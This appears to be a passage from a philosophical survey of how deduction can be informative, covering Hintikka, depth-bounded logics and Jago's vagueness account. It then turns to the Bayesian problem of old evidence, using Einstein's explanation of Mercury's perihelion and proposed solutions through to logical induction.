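Depth information is the limit that surface information approaches as we keep adding detail. It counts only descriptions that contain no contradiction, hidden or open. By this measure the fourth description has zero probability from the start, so the deduction adds nothing. Depth information is the same as Bar-Hillel and Carnap's semantic information, so Hintikka could agree with them that deduction adds none of it.

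Nobody can calculate depth information in general. Every hidden contradiction appears at some depth, but we have no general way of working out which. If we had one, we could add detail up to that depth and see whether a contradiction had appeared, which would tell us, for any statement made with "all" and "some", whether it was contradictory. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no mechanical method can do this. Adding detail settles the question if a contradiction appears, but if none has appeared yet, one still might. Hintikka thought that a measure of information that nobody could calculate was "well-nigh absurd", because we want to be able to review how much we know.

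He also thought his account vindicated Kant, who held that mathematical proofs go beyond the concepts they start from. On Hintikka's reading, the proofs add new individuals, such as the particular triangle that a geometer draws and the extra lines drawn across it. In the village example, the premise gives us Ann and Bob, whom she trusts. To reach the conclusion, we also have to consider Carl, whom Bob trusts.

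### Deductions that Hintikka's measure leaves out

In 2008 the philosopher Sebastian Sequoiah-Grayson objected that the gain appears only for a restricted class of deductions. If an argument uses only "and", "or", "not" and "if", a complete description is a row of a truth table, and no row contradicts itself. For arguments that involve properties but no relations, such as the one that Socrates is mortal, the complete descriptions contain no hidden contradictions either. In both cases, surface and depth information are equal, so the deduction adds no information.

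Hintikka accepted this result and thought "tautology" was a good name for the truths of such a simple logic. But the truth table for a long argument can be too big for any computer to finish, so it is odd to say that working out the answer would give us no information. Jago (2011) remarks in *The Content of Deduction* that first-year logic students also struggle with arguments that don't put one "all" or "some" inside another.

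Larese (2023), in *Hintikka's conception of syntheticity as the introduction of new individuals*, thinks the basic idea is worth saving but objects to how Hintikka counts individuals. "Someone sang and someone danced" has depth 1 because neither "someone" lies inside the other, but we have to think of two people to understand it, since the singer and the dancer may be different. "For any three people, the first trusts the second and the second likes the third" has depth 3, but it means only that everyone trusts everyone and everyone likes everyone, which we can understand by thinking of two people.

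Hintikka's preferred definition also treats the individuals in the conclusion as given from the start. On that definition, the deduction about Ann, Bob and Carl introduces no new individuals, because its conclusion already involves three people. Larese thinks this is wrong because the premise involves only two.

In 1975 Hintikka and Veikko Rantala tried to describe worlds that are impossible but look possible. They imagined two players testing a statement by drawing individuals from an urn. In an ordinary world the contents of the urn stay the same, and in an impossible one they may change between draws. If nothing changes during the first d draws, testing statements of depth d or less will not reveal that the world is impossible. Someone who can reason only up to depth d will therefore take it to be possible.

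Jago replies with the example of Anna, who proves a theorem without writing a line of depth greater than d. Since she did this by skill, she must be able to reason at depth d, so only worlds that behave normally up to that depth look possible to her. Her theorem is the last line of the proof, so its depth is at most d and it is true in all those worlds. The model therefore implies that she knew the theorem before she proved it.

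### Assumptions that go beyond the premises

D'Agostino and Floridi keep the idea of different levels but apply it to arguments made with "and", "or", "not" and "if", where Hintikka found no gain. They attribute the problem to the usual definitions of these words in terms of truth. If "p or q" is true, then p is true or q is true. Information does not work this way, since I can know that my keys are in my coat or my bag without knowing which.

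D'Agostino and Floridi therefore define logical words such as "or" and "if" by what we can conclude from information we actually have. Suppose we have "p or q" and "not p". Adding "not q" would break the rule for "or", so q is already settled. They compare this to an easy move in sudoku, where the numbers already on the grid leave only one that fits. Similar rules let us conclude q from "if p then q" and p, and "not p" from "if p then q" and "not q".

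Now consider a different argument. We know "p or q", "if p then r" and "if q then r", and we want to deduce r. None of these rules gets us there from the premises as they stand, so we have to reason by cases:

- Suppose p. Then r follows from "if p then r".
- Suppose not p. Then q follows from "p or q", and r follows from "if q then r".

We get r whether we assume p or "not p", but neither assumption was in the premises. D'Agostino and Floridi call a temporary assumption like this virtual information, after the virtual particles of physics, which appear out of nothing and quickly vanish. In their example from geometry, Euclid seems to have proved that certain triangles match by moving one on top of the other. If the triangles are mirror images, we have to lift one out of the plane and turn it over, and people who lived in a flat world would have to imagine a space they had never been in.

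"Depth" here means the number of assumptions nested one inside another, not the number of individuals. The argument "p or q, not p, so q" has depth 0 because it needs no virtual information, and the argument by cases has depth 1. A proof can make any number of assumptions one after another and still have depth 1.

An argument of depth 2 needs a second assumption inside the first. Suppose we are told that a match will go ahead if it is warm and dry, warm and wet, cold and dry, or cold and wet. To deduce that it will go ahead, we first assume that it is warm. This is not enough to reach a conclusion, so within that assumption we assume that it is dry and then, separately, that it is wet. We then do the same for cold.

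### What each level costs

Arguments are divided this way because each extra level takes more computing. At depth 0, a computer can mark every part of every statement as true, false or unknown, and use each new mark to settle neighbouring parts until nothing changes. An argument n symbols long has at most about n parts, and each mark requires checking at most about n neighbours, so the work grows no faster than n². For depth k, D'Agostino and Floridi give an upper limit on the work that grows as n to the power 2k + 2.

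The last column of this table shows how long an argument of 1,000 symbols would take at a billion steps a second, if the limit were the exact number of steps:

| Depth | Limit | Effect of doubling the length | Time for 1,000 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | n² | 4 times the work | a thousandth of a second |
| 1 | n⁴ | 16 times | 17 minutes |
| 2 | n⁶ | 64 times | 32 years |

Real programs may do much better than these limits, which matter for how they grow. At any fixed depth the exponent is fixed, which is what computer scientists usually require of a feasible method. Unlimited nesting gives the whole of ordinary propositional logic, where the limit becomes exponential.

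This gives an objective sense in which some deductions are more informative than others. At depth 0, anyone who has the premises can check with little computation whether they have the conclusion, so it is fair to say they already had it. Deeper arguments require them to go further beyond what they were given and can take more work.

*Semantic Information and the Trivialization of Logic* defends this with the standard that someone who understands a statement should be able to tell, in practice, whether they have the information that it is true, the information that it is false, or neither. The ordinary meanings of "or" and "if" fail this standard because, for hard arguments, nobody can tell this in a reasonable time. The meanings that D'Agostino and Floridi use at depth 0 meet it.

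The paper also answers an argument of Floridi's. If you ask when the train leaves, and someone replies that either it leaves at 10.30 or it doesn't, you learn nothing. Floridi concluded that we can treat everyone as already having the information in every logical truth. But we can see at a glance that the reply about the train is empty. When a logical truth is too complicated for us to recognise as one, being told it is like being told an ordinary fact, and it may change what we do.

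The theory still has the surprising result that no logical truth has depth 0, because there are no premises to start from. Even "it is raining or it is not raining" needs an assumption, so it has depth 1. D'Agostino and Floridi accept this and point out that ordinary reasoning makes no use of such statements. Still, this means depth doesn't always match what people find difficult. The argument about the match is another example, since it has depth 2 but anyone can follow it.

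The length of a proof doesn't affect its depth either. One of their examples reaches its conclusion from seven premises in eleven steps, all at depth 0, though a truth table for it would have 128 rows. A proof with a million such steps would also have depth 0. Chaining any number of proofs of the same depth doesn't increase the depth. If a lemma follows from the premises at depth 1, and a theorem follows from the premises and the lemma at depth 1, then the theorem follows from the premises at depth 1.

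### Adding "all" and "some"

D'Agostino, Larese and Sanjay Modgil extended this approach to arguments with "all" and "some". In *Hintikka on the informativeness of logical deduction*, D'Agostino and Larese present the result as an infinite series of logics that improves on Hintikka's way of counting individuals.

On one account, a proof is uninformative, or in Kant's word analytic, if it considers no more individuals than its premises give us and uses no virtual information. To count the individuals, we rewrite each premise so that every "all" and "some" comes at the front, using as few of these words as possible. "Everyone sang and everyone danced" needs only one, because it means that everyone did both, whereas "Someone sang and someone danced" needs two. The total for all the premises is the number of individuals they give us.

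This gives the result that Larese thinks is right for the case of Ann, Bob and Carl. "Everyone trusts someone" involves two people and the proof needs three, so the deduction is informative. The reverse deduction starts from the denial of the conclusion, which already involves three people, so it adds nobody new. Because the count does not include the conclusion, it can differ between the two deductions.

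The new system also avoids the problem that made Hintikka's depth information impossible to compute. Each logic in the series covers only some of the arguments with "all" and "some", and a mechanical method can decide which ones. No such method exists for the full logic, which we approach by removing the limits.

### Deductions on the borderline

Jago doubts there is a sharp line between deductions that inform us and ones that don't. He starts from the idea that a deduction informs us if it rules out a scenario that seemed possible, where the premises are true and the conclusion is false. The problem is to find such scenarios without including ones that nobody could take seriously.

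If we allowed scenarios in which a statement is both true and false, we could easily find some for a deduction to rule out. But then even "A, therefore A" could be informative, since it would rule out a scenario in which A is both true and false. Jago thinks a rational person would never have regarded such a scenario as possible, so ruling it out teaches them nothing.

Jago's own account begins with scenarios, which are all the possible ways of marking statements as true or false, however absurd. If the marks in a scenario contradict one another, there is a proof that they do, and Jago orders these scenarios by the length of the shortest such proof. If A is marked both true and false, the length is 0. If A and "if A then B" are marked true and B is marked false, the proof takes one step. No rational person would accept either scenario. If the shortest proof takes thousands of steps, the scenario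 may seem possible.

This makes "if A then B, A, so B" uninformative. But suppose we are given p₁, "if p₁ then p₂", "if p₂ then p₃", and so on up to p₁₀₀₀, and deduce p₁₀₀₀. Showing that the conclusion cannot be false takes 999 steps. If a scenario seemed possible whenever ruling it out took at least 100 steps, this deduction would be informative.

Jago refuses to choose such a number. He compares the problem to a row of colour samples that changes gradually from red to yellow. Neighbouring samples look the same, so no sample seems to be the last red one, but the first is clearly red and the last is clearly not. Similarly, a single step is clearly uninformative and a very long proof clearly can be informative. For some deductions in between, he is inclined to think there is no fact about whether they are informative, though he allows that other theories of vagueness would fit his account.

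This explains how a proof can teach us something even though none of its steps does. But the length of a proof depends on which rules we allow, as Jago recognises, because a more powerful rule might replace fifty steps with one. The length of the shortest proof can also be a poor guide to difficulty. Some short proofs are very hard to find, while the chain to p₁₀₀₀ is long but easy.

### Procedures and inferability

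In *The paradox of inference and the non-triviality of analytic information*, the logician Marie Duží distinguishes two kinds of information. Empirical information is about the state of the world. Analytic information consists of procedures, which Duží calls constructions, for arriving at a truth. Neither "7 + 5 = 12" nor "144 ÷ 12 = 12" has any empirical content, because both are true whatever the world is like. But they involve different calculations, so their analytic content is different.

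On this view, a valid deduction adds no empirical content to its premises, but it may add analytic content. This fits mathematics well, since a theorem can connect calculations that nobody had connected before. But the view may overstate what trivial deductions add. From p we can deduce "p or q", and the procedure for checking "p or q" involves q, which was not in the premise. If that makes the conclusion informative, we can produce unlimited new information by adding whatever we like after "or".

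The philosopher Fred Dretske held that information must be about something, that it must be true, and that someone must be able to send it so that the receiver comes to know it. In *Towards an Inferentialist Account of Information Through Proof-Theoretic Semantics*, Collinson, Eckhardt and Pym (2026) replace truth with inferability. Their basic unit of information, the inferon, comes with a set of simple rules, such as "from 'the alarm is ringing', infer 'there is smoke'". A message gives someone information if they can derive what it is about from its rules together with the rules they already have. So a thermometer informs only people who have a rule connecting its reading with the temperature.

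This makes information depend on the receiver, which seems right for deduction, since a proof may inform a student but not the teacher. But the test is whether the receiver could derive the statement, so it does not distinguish someone who has derived it from someone who could but has not. Justification logic also had this difficulty. Collinson and colleagues mainly want to model how information flows through distributed systems, and they treat numerical measures as a possible extension.

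### A trivial step and a hard theorem

The accounts differ on how much information three deductions add: the simple step from "p or q" and "not p" to q, the long chain to p₁₀₀₀, and the deduction of Pythagoras's theorem from Euclid's axioms.

| Account | Simple step | Long chain | Pythagoras's theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic information | none | none | none |
| Surface information | none | none | some, if the proof needs new individuals |
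| Depth-bounded logics | depth 0 | depth 0 | more than depth 0, on Euclid's proof |
| Vague content | none | some, if the chain is long enough | some |
| Analytic information | possibly some | possibly some | some |
| Inferability | derivable | derivable | derivable |

To prove Pythagoras's theorem, Euclid draws several lines that are not part of the figure the theorem describes, which is the kind of addition Hintikka had in mind. He also relies on earlier theorems about parallel lines, and he proved some of these by supposing them false, which introduces virtual information, and deriving a contradiction.

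Jago counts the long chain as informative because a rational person could believe all the premises and not yet see that p₁₀₀₀ follows. D'Agostino and Floridi, however, give it depth 0 because deriving p₁₀₀₀ never requires assuming anything beyond the premises. Depth 0 is better understood as a limit on the kind of reasoning that a deduction needs. It cannot mean that the deduction teaches nobody anything, because a person with limited time and attention can still learn something from such a chain.

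Sagüillo thinks that the puzzle needs no new measure because it confuses the information that premises contain with the information that somebody has extracted from them. As he puts it, "propositions imply and people infer". The step to q and the proof of Pythagoras's theorem both give us knowledge that the conclusion was contained in the premises. He also doubts that comparing descriptions of possible worlds resembles what mathematicians do, since they usually reason from the premises towards a conclusion to show that it follows. His account describes well what both deductions have in common, but it doesn't explain why one is so much harder than the other. Depth-bounded logics and Jago's account are meant to capture that difference.

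## Discovering that a theory entails a known fact

Scientists sometimes work out that a theory entails a fact they have known for decades. Their confidence in the theory can then rise sharply, even though they have observed nothing new and the deduction rules out no possibility that the theory left open. The best-known case is Einstein's explanation of Mercury's orbit.

### Mercury's perihelion

Mercury's orbit is an ellipse that slowly turns, so its perihelion, the point nearest the Sun, moves forward a little on each circuit. According to UNLV's *mercury perihelion shift*, it moves by about 574 seconds of arc a century, mostly because the other planets pull on Mercury. In 1859 Le Verrier used Newton's theory to calculate how much motion these pulls would cause, and found that it was less than the observed motion. On modern figures the unexplained part is 43 seconds of arc a century, a rate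 at which the perihelion would take three million years to go once round the Sun.

Le Verrier had explained Uranus's orbit by proposing an unseen planet, so he proposed another, which he called Vulcan. The astronomer Hugo von Seeliger suggested a ring of small particles around the Sun. Eva and Hartmann (2019) write in *On the Origins of Old Evidence* that neither idea was a serious competitor to Einstein's by 1915.

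Einstein published his derivation on 18 November 1915. MathPages' *Conquering the Perihelion* points out that he had not quite reached the final equations of general relativity, but the derivation used only the equations for empty space and carried over unchanged. It can be set out like the earlier predictions:

- H: general relativity.
- A: the Sun's gravitational field is the same in all directions and does not change; Mercury moves through it like a point, with no other force acting on it; the calculations of the other planets' pulls are correct.
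- E: Mercury's perihelion advances by about 43 seconds of arc a century more than those pulls explain.

Astronomers then put the excess at 45 seconds, give or take 5. Einstein wrote that the result gave him palpitations. Howson (2017), in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, says practically all physicists, then and now, have regarded it as the most powerful of the three early tests of the theory. The other two, the bending of starlight and the reddening of light by gravity, were predicted effects that nobody had yet measured.

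### Why old evidence seems to confirm nothing

In 1980 Clark Glymour argued that the probabilistic account of confirmation cannot make sense of this. By 1915 astronomers had known E for half a century, so its probability was 1. The overall probability of E is an average of its probability if H is true and its probability if H is false. An average of two probabilities can be 1 only if both are 1, so P(E|H) is 1 too. Bayes' theorem then gives

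P(H|E) = P(H) × P(E|H) / P(E) = P(H) × 1 / 1 = P(H)

E does not change the probability of H, so it does not confirm H. D, R, L and Z are all 0. Glymour's other examples were Copernicus, who relied on observations going back many centuries, and Newton, who argued for gravitation from laws that Kepler had already established.

Observations are never quite certain, but this does little to explain how a known fact can strongly support a theory. If E has a probability of 0.99, and H, which entails E, has a probability of 0.3, then learning E for certain would raise the probability of H only to 0.303. Yet the already known orbit of Mercury seemed to support relativity strongly.

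David Christensen pointed out that the measure S = P(H|E) − P(H|not-E) gives a much higher score in such a case. Because H entails E, P(H|not-E) is 0, so S equals the final probability of H, 0.303. But this means any two nearly certain facts that H entails score almost the same. By this measure, tomorrow's sunrise would support relativity about as well as Mercury's orbit does. If E is certain, S is undefined, because P(H|not-E) would require dividing by zero.

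Glymour's argument raises two problems. The first is how deriving E in 1915 could make Einstein more confident in his theory when he already knew E. The second is why we still call E good evidence for relativity when it no longer changes anyone's mind. Garber called these the historical and ahistorical problems, and later writers call them the dynamic and static problems. The static problem also affects evidence that was new when scientists found it. The 1919 eclipse observations made physicists more confident in relativity, but anyone who knows the result today gives it a probability of 1.

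### Why the evidence still counts

Ellery Eells suggested that E is evidence for H if it raised the probability of H at some time in the past. This works for the eclipse but not for Mercury, where E was known before H existed, so learning E never made H more probable.

In the 1980s Howson proposed that we imagine removing E from what a scientist knows, and ask how much learning E would then raise the probability of H. This is easy if E is a series of coin tosses and H is a claim about the coin's bias. It is harder in the Mercury case, because so much else depended on E. Someone who knows E also knows "E or Q" for every statement Q, and it is unclear which of these to remove as well. Without E, Le Verrier would not have proposed Vulcan, and in other cases nobody would have thought of the theory. Eells added that knowing E might once have saved a scientist's life, so that without it he would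 not be alive to have any beliefs about H.

By 2017 Howson had abandoned this approach and interpreted probability as a relation between statements, not as what somebody believes at a certain time. On this view, P(E|H) depends on what H and the background assumptions imply about E, whether or not anyone has observed it. General relativity gives E a probability of about 1. Newton's theory predicts no excess, so it makes an observed excess of 45 seconds extremely improbable. Howson treats Newton's theory as the only serious rival, so he can use the probability it gives E as P(E|not-H).

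Suppose this figure is one in a million. The evidence then multiplies the odds on relativity by a million, so odds of 1 to 1,000 become 1,000 to 1. We therefore do not need an exact starting probability for relativity, as long as it is not negligible. Howson thinks it was not negligible, because the theory was simple and unified, and because physicists accepted it quickly after the early tests.

He warns against measuring support by the factor of a million alone, because anyone can build the evidence into an absurd hypothesis. A run of 100 coin tosses favors "this exact run of 100 coin tosses would occur, and most of the Moon is made of green cheese" over "the coin is fair" by an enormous factor. The first hypothesis remains improbable only because its starting probability is negligible.

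One in a million is too low for Newton's theory, though, because the theory rules out an excess only if there is no unseen matter near the Sun. This is an instance of Duhem's problem. If physicists gave such matter a 5 per cent probability, and a 1 in 10 chance of producing about the right effect if it existed, the probability of E on Newton's theory would be at least 0.005, and the factor would be at most 200. That is still strong evidence, and each failed search for Vulcan makes it stronger.

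Howson's calculation explains why Mercury's orbit still counts in favour of relativity, if we accept his interpretation of probability. Eva and Hartmann do not pursue this approach, because most people who use Bayes' theorem in this debate take probabilities to be personal degrees of belief. The approach also leaves something to explain about 1915, when Einstein learned what probability relativity gave E. On Howson's view, that probability was the same before Einstein did the calculation as afterwards.

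### Learning that H entails E

Garber (1983), in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, argued that the discovery that H entails E, rather than E itself, raised Einstein's confidence. We can call this discovery X.

The usual theory of probability does not allow anyone to discover X. It requires a rational person's degrees of belief to be coherent, which means that they would never accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money overall. Suppose that H does entail E. Someone who gave X a probability below 1 would, at the right price, bet against it and lose in every possible world. So X must have a probability of 1 from the start, and learning it changes nothing. The same argument applies to every logical truth, so a coherent person is logically omniscient. As soon as such a person thinks of a theory, they see which known facts it entails, and their starting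 probability for the theory already takes those facts into account.

Garber also found this unreasonable for a more general reason. Not knowing the smallest prime number above a million (1,000,003) seems no more irrational than not knowing how many books are in the Library of Congress.

I. J. Good had suggested letting probabilities "evolve". Someone who learns that H entails E would change P(E|H) to 1 and then adjust their other beliefs until they are coherent again. Garber objected that this does not determine the new probability of H. If H has a probability of 0.4 and "H and E" has a probability of 0.3, the two must become equal, but we could lower the probability of H, raise that of "H and E", or change both. With old evidence the method changes nothing, because P(E|H) is already 1.

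Garber's own solution was to reconsider what counts as a possible world. He preferred to think of probability theory as a pocket calculator, into which a scientist enters only the statements that matter for one problem, rather than as a scientific robot whose language can express everything and whose possible worlds are all the logically possible ones. Here the scientist enters H, E and X, each as a single unanalysed statement. The possible worlds are then the combinations of truth and falsity for these three statements. X is false in some of them, so betting against X no longer guarantees a loss.

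The scientist still knows what X means, so Garber adds one rule, that if H and X are both true, E is true too. He then gives an example in which E is certain, so only the four combinations of truth values in which E is true have any probability.

| | X: H entails E | not-X | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| not-H | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Total | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |

H starts with a probability of 0.4. Once the scientist learns X, only the first column remains, and the probability of H rises to 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75, even though E was certain throughout.

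The claim that a theory H entails a fact E is different from the claim "if H then E", which is true whenever E is true. Anyone who knew in 1915 how Mercury's perihelion moves could be certain that "if relativity is true, Mercury's perihelion advances as observed", simply because it does. But that knowledge alone could not make them certain that relativity entails the advance.

### What Garber proved

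Garber proved that such examples exist in all but some trivial cases. For any starting probabilities of H and X strictly between 0 and 1, there are infinitely many ways to fill in the table so that E is certain, the rule about X holds, and learning X raises the probability of H.

The proof does not show that learning X ought to raise the probability of H. With the same totals, a scientist could put 0.1 instead of 0.3 in the top left cell and 0.3 in each of the others. Learning X would then lower the probability of H from 0.4 to 0.25. With 0.16 in that cell, learning X would make no difference. Garber shows that X confirms H exactly when X is more probable if H is true than if H is false. In the table above, these probabilities are 0.75 and about 0.17. He could find no illuminating general description of when this condition should hold. It should not hold, for example, if H is a hypothesis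 in biology and E is Kepler's laws.

Howson has two main objections. First, sentences can be coded as numbers, so X, the statement that H entails E, corresponds to a statement of arithmetic, and he finds it bizarre that arithmetic should confirm a theory of gravity. Second, physicists, including Einstein, have always said that the motion of Mercury confirmed relativity, not that the derivation did. He accepts that the derivation probably raised Einstein's confidence, but a drug could also do that without being evidence.

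The comparison with a drug is unfair, because the derivation gave Einstein a reason for his confidence. But Howson is right that X by itself is not evidence for relativity. If astronomers had measured an excess of 20 seconds, give or take 1, the same derivation would have counted heavily against the theory. X and E support H together, and people change their minds about H when they learn the second of the two.

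Another objection, from Eells, is that Garber's scientist knows some logic but not the rest. The scientist must be certain of "if U then V" when it is true because of the words "and", "or" and "not" alone, but can doubt that U entails V. Garber replies that we can require certainty about these simple entailments without losing much. The entailments that matter in physics involve "all" and "some" and a good deal of mathematics.

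Garber suggested his idea to Glymour before Glymour's book came out. Glymour agreed that discovering a connection between theory and evidence is what matters, but concluded that we should study the connection and ignore degrees of belief. Garber answered that Glymour's own theory, like the simple deductive view, allows contrived auxiliaries such as the one that linked Boyle's reading to a Moon made of green cheese. Garber thinks we can't explain why such connections provide no support without considering how probable the auxiliaries are.

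### When learning X should raise confidence

Several philosophers have looked for assumptions that guarantee the rise and are reasonable for a scientist like Einstein. Richard Jeffrey proposed a set in 1983. Let Y be the statement that H entails not-E, for example that relativity entails some other figure for Mercury. X and Y cannot both be true if H is consistent. Jeffrey's most important assumption is that learning "X or Y", that is, learning that H entails either E or not-E, would not make H less probable.

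The proof is short. E is certain, so H is false if Y is true. "H and (X or Y)" is therefore as probable as "H and X". This gives

P(H|X or Y) = P(H and X) / [P(X) + P(Y)]

P(H|X) = P(H and X) / P(X)

The second is larger because it has a smaller denominator. Jeffrey assumes that the first is at least P(H), so P(H|X) is greater than P(H).

Jeffrey was thinking of Newton, who expected his theory of gravitation to have implications for the tides before he knew what they were, and who thought more highly of the theory for that reason. Jan Sprenger, in *A Novel Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence* (2014), replies that this is a reason to work on a theory but not to believe it. A theory with more implications can be wrong in more ways. John Earman also noticed an odd restriction in Jeffrey's assumption. If X and Y are equally probable, then P(H|X) is twice P(H|X or Y), so the assumption requires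 X to at least double the probability of H. It therefore cannot hold for any theory whose probability starts above 0.5.

Earman suggested two alternatives. One is that H is more probable given X than given that H has no implication about E either way. Sprenger thinks that this comes close to assuming what we want to prove. The other is that the scientist is certain of "X or Y" from the start. In that case H can be true only if X is, and the formula becomes

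P(H|X) = P(H) / P(X)

This is the formula for a surprising prediction, with X in place of E. If relativity has a probability of 0.3, and the probability that it will turn out to give the right figure is 0.4, the derivation raises relativity's probability to 0.75. The less Einstein expected the calculation to work, the more its success should have raised his confidence in relativity.

Earman himself thought this assumption too strong, since scientists often do not know whether a theory has any bearing on a given fact. The assumption is more plausible in Einstein's case than in most, because a theory of gravity ought to yield some figure for a planet's orbit. But Earman notes that even the 1915 paper was incomplete, because Einstein had not proved that his solution of the equations was the only one for the conditions he assumed. So his calculation in November 1915 made X much more probable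 but did not strictly establish it.

### Bringing in the rivals

Stephan Hartmann and Branden Fitelson changed the meaning of X and Y in 2015. X is now the claim that H adequately explains E, and Y the claim that the best rival to H does. They make four assumptions about how probable H is in the four possible cases, and these figures satisfy them:

| Who explains E? | Probability of H |
|---|---|
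| only H | 0.8 |
| both H and its rival | 0.5 |
| neither | 0.5 |
| only the rival | 0.1 |

The assumptions are that H is more probable in the first case than in the third or fourth, more probable in the second than in the fourth, and at least as probable in the second as in the third. If X is true, we are in one of the first two cases, so the probability of H is between 0.5 and 0.8. If X is false, it is between 0.1 and 0.5. Learning X therefore makes H more probable, as long as each case has a nonzero probability.

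These assumptions seem reasonable in Einstein's case, but Eva and Hartmann found that they allow H to be most probable when both theories explain E. Suppose that H has a probability of 0.9 in that case and 0.6 when only H explains E, and that we are already fairly sure that both theories explain E. Learning that the rival does not explain E would then make H less probable, which is absurd. Eva and Hartmann rule this out by requiring H to be as probable when both theories explain E as when neither does.

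They also propose a simpler approach. Let B be the claim that H is the only available hypothesis that adequately explains E, and assume only that H is more probable if B is true than if B is false. Suppose the probability of H is 0.8 if B is true and 0.2 if B is false. If B has a probability of 0.1, the probability of H is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26. If Einstein's calculation raises the probability of B to 0.7, the probability of H rises to 0.62. Nobody has to become certain of B, so the approach can apply even when the calculation has a missing step.

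This seems the best description of 1915, when Einstein's explanation was impressive in large part because the others had failed. If many theories had explained Mercury's orbit equally well, relativity would have gained little. But the proposal succeeds partly by explaining less. It gives no reason why the calculation should raise B to 0.7 instead of 0.3, and Eva and Hartmann admit that whether scientists have such probabilities at all is an open factual question.

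Hartmann and Fitelson hoped that their version would also cover theories that explain evidence without entailing it. Kinney (2017), in *Inductive explanation and Garber–Style solutions to the problem of old evidence*, argues that it does not. Suppose doctors know that 80 per cent of people with a certain cancer smoke, and so give a probability of 0.8 that a patient with this cancer smokes. Learning that smoking explains the cancer should not change this figure, because it already reflects the statistics. When there are no such statistics, as when two chemicals have been stored together only once and the warehouse burned down, Kinney sees no independent reason to accept Hartmann and Fitelson's assumptions. His objection does not affect the Mercury example, because Einstein's explanation was a deduction.

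### Sprenger's imaginary scientist

Sprenger combines Garber's idea with Howson's earlier one. He considers the beliefs of an imaginary scientist who understands the theories but is an imperfect logician and does not know all the observations, including E. He makes three assumptions about this scientist:

- If H and X are both true, E is certain.
- If H is false, X makes no difference to the probability of E, which is above 0.
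- If H is true but does not entail E, E is not too close to certain. The exact limit depends on how strongly H and X are connected, and if they are independent, any probability below 1 will do.

He illustrates the second with a man who has had to cancel a skiing holiday and mentions that he would have bought a new jacket if he had gone. We learn nothing from this about whether he will buy one now.

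Sprenger proves that, for this scientist, H is more probable given both E and X than given E alone. For example, suppose H and X are independent, with initial probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2. The probability of E is 0.05 if H is false, and 0.3 if H is true but doesn't entail E. Learning E raises the probability of H from 0.1 to about 0.49, and then learning X raises it to about 0.69.

Eva and Hartmann doubt that the imaginary scientist's beliefs are definite enough for this, since real scientists who understand the same theories and know the same data often disagree. They also think the third assumption can fail. For example, I may be nearly certain that it is sunny while I sit at my desk, although my sitting there does not entail or explain the sunshine.

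A more basic objection, published in 2023, is that Sprenger has solved a different problem. Sprenger imagines a scientist who does not yet know E, but the dynamic problem is to explain why someone who did know E, as Einstein knew about Mercury, became more confident in H. Garber had already said that imagining a scientist without this knowledge cannot explain the increase in confidence. For the imagined scientist, E is not certain, so it can confirm H in the ordinary way and there is no problem of old evidence to solve.

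Sprenger could reply that, before the calculation, Einstein actually had the beliefs that the imaginary scientist would have after learning E. In the example, the derivation would then actually raise Einstein's confidence in the theory from 0.49 to 0.69. But this is a further assumption about Einstein, and it brings back the difficulty of saying what anyone would have believed without E.

### Did Einstein build his theory to fit Mercury?

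On Garber's answer, a theory designed to entail E gets no credit for doing so, because its designer knew X from the beginning. This agrees with Zahar's view that facts count for more when they are use-novel. Howson counts Mercury's orbit as use-novel because Einstein did not use it to construct general relativity.

In 1907 Einstein was hoping that a new theory of gravity would explain the anomaly in Mercury's perihelion. In 1913 he and Michele Besso calculated the effect from an earlier version of the theory and got 18 seconds of arc, and he later gave this failure as one of his reasons for abandoning that version. So he used the anomaly to reject a theory, but not to adjust the one he adopted, since general relativity has no adjustable number that he could have set to produce 43 seconds.

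In 2025, Vincenzo Fano examined the case using the philosopher Mario Alai's definition of use-novelty. According to Ternullo and Antonelli's summary of his chapter, he found that Mercury fits the definition quite well, but that some aspects of how Einstein used it do not fit straightforwardly. If we follow Worrall and ask whether anyone needed the fact to arrive at the theory, Einstein's efforts between 1907 and 1915 do not count against him. They do matter for the dynamic problem, because someone who has been looking for a theory that gives the right figure expects success more than someone who comes across one by accident, so X should raise the first person's confidence by less.

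### Probabilities for unsettled logical claims

All these accounts of 1915 must assign a probability to a logical or mathematical claim that nobody has yet settled. Ian Hacking proposed in 1967 that coherence should depend on what a person knows, including how much logic they know. On his view, taking a bet that is bound to lose is a mistake only for someone in a position to see that it will. Garber's own account is similar in spirit, but he objected that Hacking's proposal preserves little of the mathematics of probability and makes the theory depend on the difficult concept of knowledge.

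Garber's calculator applies all the mathematics, but only to the short list of statements entered into it. Haim Gaifman developed a similar idea in 2004 for statements of arithmetic. He requires probabilities to be coherent within the limited set of statements the reasoner is considering, not across everything that follows from them. Suppose we want to know whether a particular 200-digit number is prime. About one in 460 numbers of that size is prime, so we might start with that probability and change it as we test the number. A logically omniscient person would already know whether it is prime. A drawback of Gaifman's approach is that coherent probabilities may become incoherent when we add another statement to the set.

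In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and four co-authors published an algorithm, logical induction, that assigns probabilities to all the statements of a mathematical language and keeps revising them as a separate program proves theorems. The algorithm treats probabilities as prices. A share in a statement pays 1 dollar if the statement is true, so a probability of 0.3 means anyone can buy or sell the share for 30 cents. Garrabrant and his colleagues replace the requirement of coherence with the weaker requirement that no trader using a reasonably fast method of calculation can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

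The algorithm meets this requirement by simulating more and more such traders and setting prices that they cannot jointly exploit. If the prices of a family of provable statements stayed too low, some trader could keep buying them and profit when they were proved. The algorithm therefore learns to give such statements a high probability before anyone has proved them. If no fast method can predict the distant digits of pi, it learns to give each possible digit a probability of about 1 in 10. In the limit, every provable statement gets a probability of 1, and all the probabilities are coherent.

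The algorithm's probabilities need not be coherent at any particular time. Its guarantees concern the long run, with no useful bound on how long that is, and it is far too slow to use. It does show that a reasoner can be uncertain about logic in a principled way and still learn from proofs. But it does not determine what probability Einstein should have given X before his calculation, or how much more confident in relativity he should have been afterward.
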